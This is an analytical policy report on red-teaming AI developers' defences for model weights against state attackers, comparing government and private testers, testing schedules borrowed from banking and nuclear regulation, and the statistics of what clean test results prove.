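The best reason to use a government team is that it can try attacks nobody at the company has imagined. Its techniques come from years of operations against real targets, and many are secret. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models, and adds that some of its best tools have long been highly classified. This comparison leaves out private firms and concerns tests of models, but many of the same people and tools could be used to attack a company's network.

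An agency with a stock of zero-days can also use several at once. It could break into a phone, a router and a server on the same night to test whether the defenders recognise a single attack or investigate three separate faults.

The agencies are better than contractors at imitating an attacker who targets employees, but the rules of an exercise limit this advantage. CIA officers know how to pick out an employee and win them over across many months, which few contractors have done. A hostile service can also threaten an engineer's parents in their home country. No American agency could do that to an innocent person for practice, so neither kind of team can rehearse the harshest methods.

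Agencies also know how particular adversaries behave, and a team that has watched a hacking group can copy its habits as well as its tools. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes one such group, Volt Typhoon, which is linked to the Chinese government and spent ten months inside a small Massachusetts utility. In 2024 CISA reported that China had kept access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years.

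Some of that knowledge becomes public through reports such as CISA's, and agencies can share more in private. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it could reveal sources or methods, but argues that agencies can still teach developers what they have learned from guarding their own facilities. An agency could also write the attack scenario and have contractors with security clearances carry it out.

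### The price of using a secret vulnerability

It is hard to use an exploit against a careful target without leaving traces. A developer at SL4 should be logging activity on its servers and network, and its engineers can study the logs afterwards. The better the engineers, the more likely they are to work out the secret flaw, and a foreign spy already inside the network might work it out too. The agency could then lose a tool it uses abroad, while everyone who runs the same software is at risk until the maker fixes the flaw. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA. Within weeks the WannaCry worm had used one of them to spread to about 150 countries.

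The US government decides whether to keep or disclose a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. It works as follows:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat notifies the other members within one business day, and they have five business days to respond.
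3. If they disagree, the agencies concerned meet within seven business days to look for a consensus.
4. If they find none, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides. An agency that still objects can take the case to the National Security Council.

The members consider how widely people use the software, how much harm the flaw could do and how likely others are to find it. They weigh this against the flaw's value for espionage, law enforcement and military operations. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the government aims to tell the software's maker within seven business days. If they keep it secret, they reconsider the decision every year.

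A government exercise could involve this process in two ways. Testers might discover a new flaw in commercial software that the developer uses, and the developer would have to wait for a decision it had no vote in. Testers might also use a flaw that the agency already holds, which the members had agreed to keep for other purposes. Doing so would risk exposing the flaw for a benefit the members may never have weighed.

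The charter also allows the government to give selected organisations protective advice without revealing the flaw. Such advice would protect the company that received it but leave every other user exposed. Agreements with foreign partners or private companies can further restrict what an agency may disclose, so it might not be allowed to explain an exploit it had bought.

The agency could avoid much of this by testing a replica of the developer's system on its own premises. It would control the logs and could use its best exploits, then tell the developer which defences failed. It would learn nothing about the developer's guards or night staff, but contractors can test those.

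### Permission, mandates and findings

A developer's consent removes the simplest legal obstacle to testing. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, punishes access without authorisation, and a company can authorise access to its own computers. The act also exempts lawfully authorised work by intelligence agencies. But even with consent, an agency needs a mandate and a budget to test companies.

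CISA has the clearest mandate, because the Homeland Security Act allows it to give technical help, on request, to organisations outside the federal government. The NSA's security responsibilities mainly cover national security systems, which are government networks that carry classified information or serve military and intelligence work. A developer's commercial servers usually don't qualify. Cyber Command defends military networks and operates against foreign adversaries.

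The NSA and Cyber Command would therefore have a stronger basis for taking part if CISA led the exercise, or if the developer had agreed to one in a defence contract. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1513 of the act directs the Pentagon to draw up physical and cybersecurity requirements for AI systems it buys. The Pentagon could include a red-team exercise in these contract requirements.

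The CIA is the most restricted agency inside the United States, but it may be able to do some testing there. Executive Order 12333, which governs the intelligence agencies, bars the CIA from electronic surveillance inside the country, with an exception for training and testing. The order's ban on physical searches by agencies other than the FBI covers searches without consent. The order also generally requires anyone who joins an American organisation on behalf of an intelligence agency to tell an appropriate official there, so a CIA officer could perhaps apply for a job at an AI developer as a test if the chief executive knew. A cautious government lawyer could still refuse to approve such tests, because the law that created the CIA denies it any internal security functions.

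Private testers can also get into legal trouble over permission. In 2019 a sheriff in Iowa arrested two of them inside a county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired them to break in, but the county disputed its authority to permit the break-in. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. An AI developer has a harder problem, because its servers hold the conversations of customers who never agreed to let an intelligence agency see them. The developer would have to remove the conversations before the exercise or keep the testers away from them.

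Developers also have reason to worry that an agency that spies abroad might not share everything its testers find. If they find a flaw in a network switch that Chinese AI laboratories also use, the agency could lose a way into those laboratories by telling the developer.

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, offers a model for an agreement. It lets developers voluntarily give the government early access to models under terms covering confidentiality, use, intellectual property and insider risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises developers to examine how far that access goes and what safeguards apply. A developer could ask for similar terms for a red-team report, plus a date for destroying copies, but would have little way to check whether an intelligence agency had complied.

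Legal protection for companies that share threat information with the government has also become unreliable. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shielded them from some liability. The Congressional Research Service gives its expiry date as 30 January 2026, and the American Security Project gives 30 September 2026. Under either date, the Act had expired by December unless Congress renewed it again.

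### What CISA and Pentagon red teams have found

CISA has published detailed accounts of its red team's attacks on outside organisations. In 2022 the team tested a large operator of critical infrastructure, at the operator's request. It got in by phishing, moved between several sites and reached machines next to the most sensitive systems. A second login check kept it out of one of those systems, and it ran out of time to carry out a workable plan against another. The operator's staff noticed nothing, even when the team staged 13 events meant to provoke a response.

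In early 2023 the team attacked a federal agency without warning its network defenders, imitating a hostile state. It entered through a known flaw in an unpatched web server and, separately, through phishing. It took over the agency's Windows network, crossed into a partner organisation and went undetected for about five months. In another test, which CISA described in November 2024, the team broke into an infrastructure operator through a remote-control program that an earlier outside tester had left behind. The operator's managers had also given low priority to a flaw their own security staff had identified.

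These cases make CISA a credible tester because they show that it can attack a private company with consent, avoid serious damage and publish the lessons without naming the company. The cases are much weaker support for Nevo's claim that commercial testers cannot reproduce state techniques, since a contractor could also use phishing, a known flaw or a forgotten program. CISA also chose which cases to publish, and none of the targets had defenses close to SL4. The forgotten program is evidence against private testing, at least when the testers are careless.

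The Pentagon's experience is more direct evidence of whether government teams can match a top state attacker. Its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation uses red teams against military networks and weapons. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, an older annual report from the office covered more than 50 cyber assessments and found that military red teams still lagged behind advanced persistent threats. MeriTalk, describing what appears to be the same report, wrote that some red teams were finding it harder to break in, but that defences were not improving faster than foreign attackers. In fiscal year 2021 the office supported 45 assessments and found that cyber personnel were inadequately trained and tests were insufficiently planned, according to Breaking Defense (2022).

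Working for a government therefore does not make a red team equal to a state attacker. However, the findings are several years old and concern military test teams. The NSA's offensive operators may be much better, but there are no public results to judge them by.

The findings also indicate how scarce such testers are. Testing only five AI developers on Nevo's quarterly schedule would take almost half as many exercises a year as the Pentagon's test office supported across the military in 2021. The office has since lost staff to cuts that the Defense Secretary ordered in a memorandum of 27 May 2025 (GAO, 2026). In June 2026 GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that the cuts had limited the depth and breadth of the office's oversight, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

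The Congressional Research Service reports that an act of Congress now requires the Pentagon to give Congress a formal certification before eliminating certain red teams that support weapons tests. The same act orders an effort to address work-related stress in Cyber Command's operational force. New exercises at AI companies would draw on these strained teams unless Congress paid for more people and waited for them to train.

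### Whether AI closes the gap

In 2026 AI models began finding software flaws in large numbers. Anthropic said its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes AI agents that can find new flaws on their own and presents this as the continuation of a long trend. Private testers no longer need a large staff of rare specialists to look for zero-days.

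A US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found flaws in highly secure government systems within hours during an exercise with intelligence agencies (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had gone further, telling a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", which he said he had learned from the head of the NSA. The official's account is safer to rely on, and it is still remarkable that a private company's model found weaknesses in systems the government guards closely.

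The agencies now want to use AI companies' models in their own work. The NSA and Cyber Command set up a joint task force on using commercial AI in top-secret networks because some AI models find flaws faster than the best human hackers, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks*. Cyber Command is building systems that can switch between AI suppliers, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

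A government red team that depends on private models risks losing access to them. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026). A developer testing itself with its best unreleased model might sometimes be better equipped to find software flaws than the agency offering to test it.

The gap is narrowing even in codebreaking, the NSA's speciality. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

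AI narrows the gap between private teams and states much more in software than elsewhere. A private team with a strong model may come close to a state in attacking code, but the model gives it little help with getting past a guard or recruiting a technician, the kind of work that mainly sets OC5 operations apart. NIST warns that AI also lets state attackers develop and use zero-days faster, so the attacker that a red team must imitate is improving too.

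AI could make government teams more willing to use their zero-days in exercises. If models keep finding old flaws, a zero-day that an agency hoped to keep for years may last only months, so the agency loses less by using it. The June executive order also called for the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing repairs. The clearinghouse could handle flaws found in exercises too.

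On this evidence, private teams should do most of the testing, with full access and the strongest models available. The agencies would help most by briefing those teams, designing scenarios and occasionally using secret exploits against a replica. The Pentagon red teams that Congress protected are NSA-certified, according to Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*, and the NSA could certify private teams in a similar way. Developers would then have an independent judgement of a contractor's skill without letting the agency into their networks.

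### What the government had adopted by late 2026

The federal government has adopted some of the think tanks' proposals, mainly those for standards and advice. The administration's July 2025 plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres that would serve the military and intelligence agencies and have to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The American Security Project found in June 2026 that these standards did not yet exist. The plan also told agencies to help leading developers protect their work from hackers and insiders.

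NIST's draft SP 800-239, which it opened for comment on 27 July 2026, is a first step towards them. It analyses threats to the computers, networks and storage in an AI data centre, and recommends rigorous testing from the earliest stages of development. But it does not require red-teaming or specify who should do the testing. It also leaves buildings, staff and the supply chain to a related initiative.

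The draft is voluntary. The law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications have ended up in procurement rules and contracts, so a testing requirement added to the final version could become binding on some companies. The think tanks have a chance to argue for such a requirement at a workshop on 22 and 23 July, where NIST (2026) scheduled talks by Thiergart on SL5, by RAND on an SL3 standard and by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI unit, on a framework for data centre security.

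Section 6601 of the 2026 defence act directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by states. A proposed amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June 2026 would have added strategies for protecting the weights of advanced AI systems. Neither provision requires a red-team exercise.

The government has gone much further in testing models. Under the June executive order, the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough for special treatment. Developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create compulsory licences of the kind Gladstone proposed. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had completed the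 voluntary framework by 4 August. The tests measure a model's ability to attack other people's networks and do not assess how well its developer guards the weights.

No public source appears to confirm that any US agency has carried out an attack exercise on an AI developer's defences. Defense One (2026) reported that an NSA official spoke in August of many conversations with the leading companies, but did not name them or disclose whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. In December VandeHei wrote that the companies still secure and police themselves. The same article describes extensive NSA vetting of models, which the administration had kept quiet about, so an agency could also have tested a developer's defences in secret.

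## How often the tests should run

A test result becomes less informative each time the developer changes its defences. A red team that fails to steal the weights in March has tested only the software, staff and access rights in place at the time. By June the developer may have rewritten the interface to the weights, hired 200 people and copied a new model to another data centre. Most proposals for protecting weights don't specify how often to test.

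### The schedules on offer

A standing team can test continuously, as RAND recommends from SL3. It can catch a flaw within days of an engineer introducing it and doesn't have to relearn the system for every exercise. But its members work for the company and may come to overlook the same problems as their colleagues.

A developer can also have outsiders test a system before declaring it secure, which RAND asks for at SL2. At that point the system may hold nothing worth stealing, and flaws are easy to fix. But the test can't detect flaws the developer introduces later.

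A fixed schedule, such as Nevo's quarterly exercises for IFP, makes tests harder for managers to postpone and lets them compare one result with the next. But staff can also predict the date and might delay a risky change until the test is over.

One reason to test after major changes is that new flaws are most likely then. But somebody has to decide which changes are major, and a team in a hurry will tend to call its own change minor. Many minor changes can also combine to open a route to the weights that no single change would have opened.

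### What regulators require of banks and nuclear plants

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a European Union law that took effect in January 2025, combines several of these schedules. At least once a year, all but the smallest financial firms must test every system that supports a critical function. Clearing houses and securities depositories must also check new or changed software for vulnerabilities before deploying it for these functions. Firms that regulators select, mainly the largest, must undergo a "threat-led penetration test" at least once every three years. The testers use intelligence about a firm's likely attackers to emulate them on live systems. The regulator can ask a firm to undergo these tests more or less often.

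DORA's tests follow TIBER-EU, a method developed by the European Central Bank (ECB). The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains that the tests normally run every three years because they take so much money and effort. The interval is therefore based on the burden on banks rather than on how long a result stays valid.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). A test runs roughly as follows:

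1. The firm has up to six months to set the scope, and it hires its testers before the testing starts.
2. An outside intelligence company spends about four weeks studying the firm and the groups likely to attack it.
3. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks, using at least three scenarios. The firm's defenders do not know about the test. Testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network.
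4. The testers report within four weeks of the attack's end, and they and the defenders replay it step by step within ten.
5. After the regulator has checked the reports, the firm has eight weeks to submit a repair plan that gives the cause of each flaw, the people responsible and the expected completion date.

The tests are not pass or fail. The regulator's certificate confirms only that the firm ran the test properly, so a bank could receive one even if the red team succeeded in every scenario. The strongest sanctions are for badly run tests. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), the ECB can end such a test and make the bank repeat it, or refuse the certificate.

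Britain's equivalent, CBEST, has no fixed interval. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators request a test as part of regular supervision or after an incident, and a firm can also volunteer. A test after an incident helps check whether the firm's repairs work. The project takes nine to 12 months on average, and the Bank allots about 14 weeks of that to the attack phase.

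The results suggest that many weaknesses can be found without such an elaborate test. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* reports that testers used 469 successful tactics in 13 assessments in 2025, or about 36 per assessment. The weaknesses they exploited included unpatched systems, passwords in spreadsheets and helpdesks that barely checked callers' identities. A standing team could find most of these in an ordinary week of work.

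The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has staged mock armed attacks on power plants since 1991. It tested each plant about once every eight years before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later shortened the interval to three years. NRC (2013) described mock attacks repeated over three days and nights. The attackers varied their methods and targets and kept them secret from the guards. According to the NRC, plant operators run their own exercises in the years between inspections.

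Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the commissioners decided to have operators run the inspection drills themselves by 2028, with the agency only observing. Operators had wanted a greater say. An NRC official told Nuclear News that the agency was not giving up all control. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), noting that Congress had mandated the agency-led programme. AI developers would probably press for the same concession, so a law that fixed only the interval between tests would fail to settle who runs them, which is also important.

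| Regime | Interval | Duration | Tester | After a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA with TIBER-EU | At least every three years, unless the regulator changes it; simpler tests every year | At least 12 weeks of attack | Outside testers for the largest banks; other firms may use approved staff but need outsiders at least every third test | Firm submits a repair plan; no pass or fail |
| CBEST | None fixed | 9 to 12 months, with about 14 weeks for the attack phase | Accredited company that the firm hires | Regulator supervises repairs |
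| US nuclear plants | At least every three years; operators' own exercises in between | Three days and nights of attacks | Mock attack force in an NRC-led drill; operators to lead by 2028 | Prompt correction of significant problems |

### What carries over to AI developers

The three-year interval for testing nuclear plants does not suit AI developers. A plant's walls, fences and vital equipment change little between tests. A developer that updates its software every week would make about 150 updates in that time, so the next red team would face a largely different system.

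The parts of an AI developer's defences also change at different speeds, so one interval won't suit them all. The NRC handles a similar problem by running its 11 security inspection procedures on different schedules: two every year, three every two years and six every three years. A developer could check the software around the weights before every update, review who has access every month, and measure a building's shielding only after construction work.

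DORA's rule for clearing houses covers every deployment, so applying it here would avoid arguments over whether a change is major. A full red-team exercise before every weekly update would be impossible, but automated checks would be manageable. The developer could list the triggers for a full exercise in advance, such as a new data centre, a new generation of chips, a redesigned weight interface or a model much more capable than the last.

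Developers could also adopt the secrecy of the European tests, for instance by setting a deadline for the next exercise and letting the testers choose when to start.

The rule that tests use live systems is riskier to copy, because a developer cannot take back leaked weights the way a bank can often reverse a mistaken payment. Testers could instead target dummy weights on the live network, which would keep much of the realism.

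### How long a weakness goes unnoticed

A calculation shows how much the interval matters. Suppose a weakness appears at a random time, tests recur every *T* months, each test finds the weakness with probability *p*, and nobody else finds it.

On average, the next test is *T*/2 months away. Finding the weakness takes 1/*p* tests on average, so after the next test the developer waits for another 1/*p* − 1 intervals. The expected exposure is therefore

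*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2).

| Chance that a test finds the weakness | Quarterly tests | Yearly tests | Three-yearly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 10.5 months | 42 months | 126 months |
| 50 percent | 4.5 months | 18 months | 54 months |
| 100 percent | 1.5 months | 6 months | 18 months |

A perfect test every three years leaves a weakness open for as long, on average, as a yearly test that has a 50 percent chance of finding it. A quarterly test needs only about a 15 percent chance of finding a weakness to catch it as quickly, on average, as that yearly test.

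These are averages, and some weaknesses last much longer. If each test has a 50 percent chance of finding a given weakness, three tests in a row will miss one weakness in eight.

Finding and fixing a weakness sooner will stop some thefts, because a state needs time to discover the weakness, work out how to use it and get the weights out. But an intruder who has already used the weakness may have built another way in, and repairing the original flaw won't remove them. Whenever a test reveals a serious weakness, the developer should also search its records for signs that someone else found it first.

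### Why frequent tests may find less

Frequent tests do better in this calculation as long as *p* stays the same, but a shorter test will probably find less. RAND allows a year for a routine state operation and several years for a top-priority one. A European bank test spends at least 12 weeks on the attack alone, almost a full 13-week quarter. A team testing every quarter would also have to plan, write its report and leave time for repairs, so it would have perhaps six weeks to attack and would tend to choose methods that work quickly.

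Giving testers a leg-up, such as the white-box access in RAND's tests, can make up for part of the missing time. But it can't show whether anyone would notice an intruder who copies a few files a week for eight months, or replace the months an agent needs to befriend an engineer. A CISA team went undetected in a federal agency for about five months, and a quarterly exercise could not have revealed that.

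For weaknesses like these, *p* may be close to zero in a short test. If each quarterly exercise has a 5 percent chance of finding one, the expected exposure is 58.5 months, which is longer than with a test every three years that finds half of them. The formula may even underestimate the exposure, because it treats the tests as independent, whereas a team that never tries to recruit an employee will miss the same weakness every time.

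Repairs also take longer than a quarterly schedule allows. Under TIBER-EU, the steps from the end of the attack to the final repair plan can take 18 weeks, plus the time the regulator needs to review the reports. A developer with quarterly exercises would then face the next attack before it had finished planning repairs from the last one, and the testers might spend their time rediscovering known flaws. Rushing is also risky. The Bank of England warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place, and it wants firms to check that repairs work.

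The ECB lets a bank start fixing a critical vulnerability while the test is still running. An AI developer could also make urgent repairs before the full procedure is finished, and take longer to investigate the causes. For instance, it could close a leaking interface the same day, then spend three months finding out why its reviewers had approved the interface.

The shortage of skilled testers also limits how often the tests can run. Quarterly exercises at just five AI developers would total 20 a year, more than Britain's 13 assessments of banks, insurers and other financial firms in 2025.

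### Combining continuous tests with rarer deep exercises

A developer can test for different kinds of weakness at different intervals. The European and nuclear regimes both combine frequent, simpler tests with a demanding one every three years. An AI developer could have a standing team look for ordinary flaws all year while an outside team carries out one long exercise.

The next table uses the same formula to show the advantage for an ordinary flaw, such as an unpatched server, and for a hidden one that only a patient attacker would find. It assumes that a quarterly exercise finds the ordinary flaw half the time and the hidden one 5 percent of the time, and that a long yearly exercise finds either half the time. The standing team's work counts as a monthly check that finds 30 percent of ordinary flaws and no hidden ones.

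| Programme | Expected exposure, ordinary flaw | Expected exposure, hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly exercises only | 4.5 months | 58.5 months |
| Long yearly exercise only | 18 months | 18 months |
| Standing team and long yearly exercise | Under 3 months | 18 months |

The percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones for AI developers. For hidden flaws, the combined programme does better than quarterly exercises only if the long exercise is much better at finding them. A developer could check this by planting a few harmless weaknesses of each kind and counting how many each team found. The counts would also provide an estimate of *p*.

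A yearly exercise might consist of six months of attack followed by six months of repairs. The attack phase would be twice the European minimum, though still short compared with a state operation. Testers could spend the first months gathering information and approaching staff before trying to reach the weights. If an agreed trigger occurred, such as the opening of a new data centre, the developer would bring the next exercise forward or test the new part separately.

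The standing team could repeat a successful attack as soon as the engineers report the flaw fixed, and again after later updates, because the developer should not wait a year to find out whether a repair worked. The team could also add the outside team's new methods to its regular checks, so that a flaw that first took six months to find might take only a few days to find again.

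## Whether passing the tests supports a claim of nation-state resistance

Under RAND's definition, an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. A developer that reached SL5 could make that claim without being plainly wrong, but RAND would not be vouching for it. The definition is too weak to support telling customers and the government that a foreign state would probably fail to steal the weights, even if no red team had succeeded in several years of testing. It is based on what experts expected a list of defences to achieve, and red-team results can only add support.

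### How RAND derived the levels

Expert judgement went into every step. RAND's chapter on methods counts 32 interviewees, while the conclusion of the same report counts 31. Besides the company staff and government specialists, they included six experts from the information security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at leading developers, and two specialists in insider threats. The work went roughly as follows:

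1. RAND defined the five classes of attack in consultation with experts. The classes mark points on a continuous scale, so a real operation can fall between two of them.
2. It compiled the 38 methods of attack. A method qualified if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, if several experts testified to secret uses, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.
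3. Experts estimated how often each class of attack would succeed with each method. They then saw provisional scores, objected to some of them and argued in workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The final scores are therefore RAND's sense of where opinion centred, not calculated averages.
4. RAND assigned defensive measures to levels. A measure against a particular method belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that method. Experts then helped adjust the lists, for instance to add overlapping defences.

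Eight attack methods score 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so only a company that worries about states needs defenses against them.

The cut-off leaves some risk. A score of 1 covers any chance of success up to 20 percent, so a level can omit measures against a method that works 15 percent of the time. An attacker who tried four independent methods like this would succeed with at least one 48 percent of the time. That figure overstates the danger to a well-defended company, because the scores assume a target with only SL1 protection and count any step towards the weights as a success.

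But the same assumption exposes a larger gap in the argument for SL5, because the experts scored OC5 attacks on an ordinary technology company, not on an SL5 system. The scores help a defender decide what to prepare for, but they don't show how often a prepared defender would stop those attacks.

RAND's lists of measures are more useful for refuting a claim of nation-state resistance than for confirming one. A company that consistently falls short of the SL5 list has probably not reached SL5, but adopting every measure on it only meets what experts guessed was the minimum.

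RAND also thought its assessments might understate the threat. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew about had never become public. Red teams can't copy a method they have never heard of, so their tests may understate the threat too.

The scores are also dated, because they describe what was feasible in 2024. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individual attackers. An attack that once took ten professionals may now take one person with a good model. States can use the same models, so a claim to resist OC5 should state the date it applies to.

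### Experts who disagreed about SL4 and SL5

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed over details of SL3. Above that level, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND looked for reasonable compromises when advice conflicted, but compromising between these two views doesn't show that the truth lies between them.

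The experts also disagreed about particular defences. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the company cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Some said that limiting the rate of outgoing data is extremely useful and need not disrupt legitimate work, while others said it is ineffective and very harmful to that work. The experts agreed more about which measures belong on each list than about which ones provide the most protection. So if a company adopts most of the SL5 list but skips the network isolation, nobody can say with much confidence how much protection it has lost.

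A realistic test could partly settle whether the defences would resist a nation-state. Suppose a board gives equal odds to an optimistic view of its defences, in which a top-priority state operation would succeed 10 percent of the time, and a pessimistic view, in which it would succeed 90 percent of the time. If a simulated attack as strong as the real operation failed, the board should raise its confidence in the optimistic view from 50 to 90 percent.

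A weak test can seriously undermine a claim of nation-state resistance but can do very little to support it. Suppose the board can afford only a small exercise, in which the red team would succeed 5 percent of the time if the optimists are right and 20 percent if the pessimists are. If the red team fails, the board should raise its confidence in the optimistic view only from 50 to 54 percent, because the red team would probably have failed either way. Four failures in a row would raise it to just 67 percent. But if the red team succeeds on its first attempt, the board should put 80 percent on the pessimistic view.

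### What a run of clean results shows

A clean result is an exercise in which the testers fail to get the weights. Suppose each exercise is as strong as the real attack and the results are independent of one another. If a real operation would succeed with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

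*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The table also shows how the bound changes if the testers succeed only half or a fifth as often as the real attacker would.

| Clean results in a row | Testers as strong as the attacker | Testers succeed half as often | Testers succeed a fifth as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent | No limit | No limit |
| 4 | 53 percent | No limit | No limit |
| 5 | 45 percent | 90 percent | No limit |
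| 12 | 22 percent | 44 percent | No limit |
| 14 | 19 percent | 39 percent | 96 percent |
| 29 | 9.8 percent | 20 percent | 49 percent |

Even if the testers matched a top state in every respect, four clean results from a year of Nevo's quarterly exercises could not rule out a 53 percent chance that the next real operation would succeed. Three years of clean results would lower that figure to 22 percent. Getting it below 10 percent would take 29 clean results, or more than seven years of exercises.

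These figures are upper bounds, and the true chance may be much lower. A developer with good reasons to trust its defences can reasonably believe that a state would succeed less than half the time, but those reasons have to come from something other than the four tests.

A claim that a state would "probably" fail needs an upper bound below 50 percent on the state's chance of success, which takes only five full-strength exercises in which the red team fails. For an SL4 claim, five exercises at RAND's maximum budget for a routine state operation would cost $50 million in total, and each would occupy 100 people for a year. A large developer could afford that, though its testers would still lack a state's legal cover and its access to other people's communications. No developer will test an SL5 claim this way, because five exercises on the scale of a top-priority operation would cost $5 billion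 in total, and each would occupy 1,000 people for years.

Smaller exercises belong in the last two columns of the table, or do worse than those columns show. If testers succeed a fifth as often as the real attacker, 12 clean results in a row rule out nothing. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI developers, and it is probably lowest for attacks that depend on recruiting people.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that no commercial service can fully simulate an OC5 attacker, so existing red-teaming gives little assurance against one. They warn that it can also create a false sense of security, because companies often give testers too little money, forbid the most useful attacks or fail to ensure that the flaws found are fixed. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to leading AI developers. The paper discloses that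 Irregular could profit from its recommendations, which include writing specifications for more demanding tests. This conflict of interest is a reason for more caution about the proposed remedy than about the admission that current tests fall short.

A developer can also miscount its clean results. Suppose testers steal the weights in the first three exercises, the engineers make repairs, and the next four exercises are clean. The developer has four clean results for the repaired system, but the three thefts are still reason to suspect that its engineers overlook weaknesses. Testers also sometimes find a serious weakness but run out of time to exploit it, and Gekker and colleagues want specifications to settle how a developer should treat such findings. A state with several more years would keep working on the weakness, so a developer that wants to claim resistance to states should not record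 the exercise as clean.

The bound also covers just one operation. RAND points out that when many operations take place, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the chance for each. If rival states mount five top-priority operations, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one obtains the weights is 41 percent, even though the developer could truthfully say that any given operation would probably fail.

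### Getting more evidence from each exercise

The calculation treats each exercise as an attack from outside that either reaches the weights or doesn't. White-box tests, tests that start with an insider's login, and tests of separate layers all provide more information than that.

An attacker usually has to gain a foothold and then reach the weights from there. If *a* is the chance of gaining the foothold and *b* is the chance of reaching the weights from it, the operation succeeds with probability *a* × *b*. A test that starts at the foothold measures only *b*, so its result still holds if the developer assumes the worst case, in which a state always gains the foothold.

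Gekker and colleagues recommend several such head starts for OC5 exercises: insider credentials, network access that stands in for a zero-day, entry to the building, and full knowledge of the system based on intelligence about real attackers. With head starts, each clean result takes much less time and effort to obtain, though the number needed for a given bound stays the same. Testers who skip a year of reconnaissance might use that year to run a dozen separate attempts, each from a different foothold. They still need top skills for the second half of the attack, however.

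Testing the layers separately, as RAND requires, adds evidence in another way. Suppose an SL5 developer tests each of its eight layers four times and every layer holds. To keep 95 percent confidence in the overall result, the developer has to apply a stricter bound to each layer, which puts an intruder's chance of getting through that layer at no more than 72 percent. An intruder has to get through all eight, so the bound on the overall chance is 0.72 to the eighth power, or about 7 percent. The developer gets this bound from 32 small tests, each against a single layer. It would take about 40 full-scale operations, with no successful breach, to give an equally low bound.

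This is the best statistical case for an SL5 claim, but it depends entirely on the multiplication, which is correct only if breaking one layer doesn't make the next one easier to break.

### Layers that fail together

If eight layers are independent and a top state attacker would beat each one half the time, it would beat all eight 0.4 percent of the time. If there is also a 10 percent chance that a single weakness defeats every layer at once, the attacker's chance of success rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.004, or about 10.4 percent, which is more than 25 times higher.

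| Layers | Fully independent | 10 percent chance of a shared weakness | 5 percent chance of a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 25 percent | 32.5 percent | 28.8 percent |
| 4 (SL4) | 6.3 percent | 15.6 percent | 10.9 percent |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.4 percent | 10.4 percent | 5.4 percent |
| 16 | 0.002 percent | 10.0 percent | 5.0 percent |

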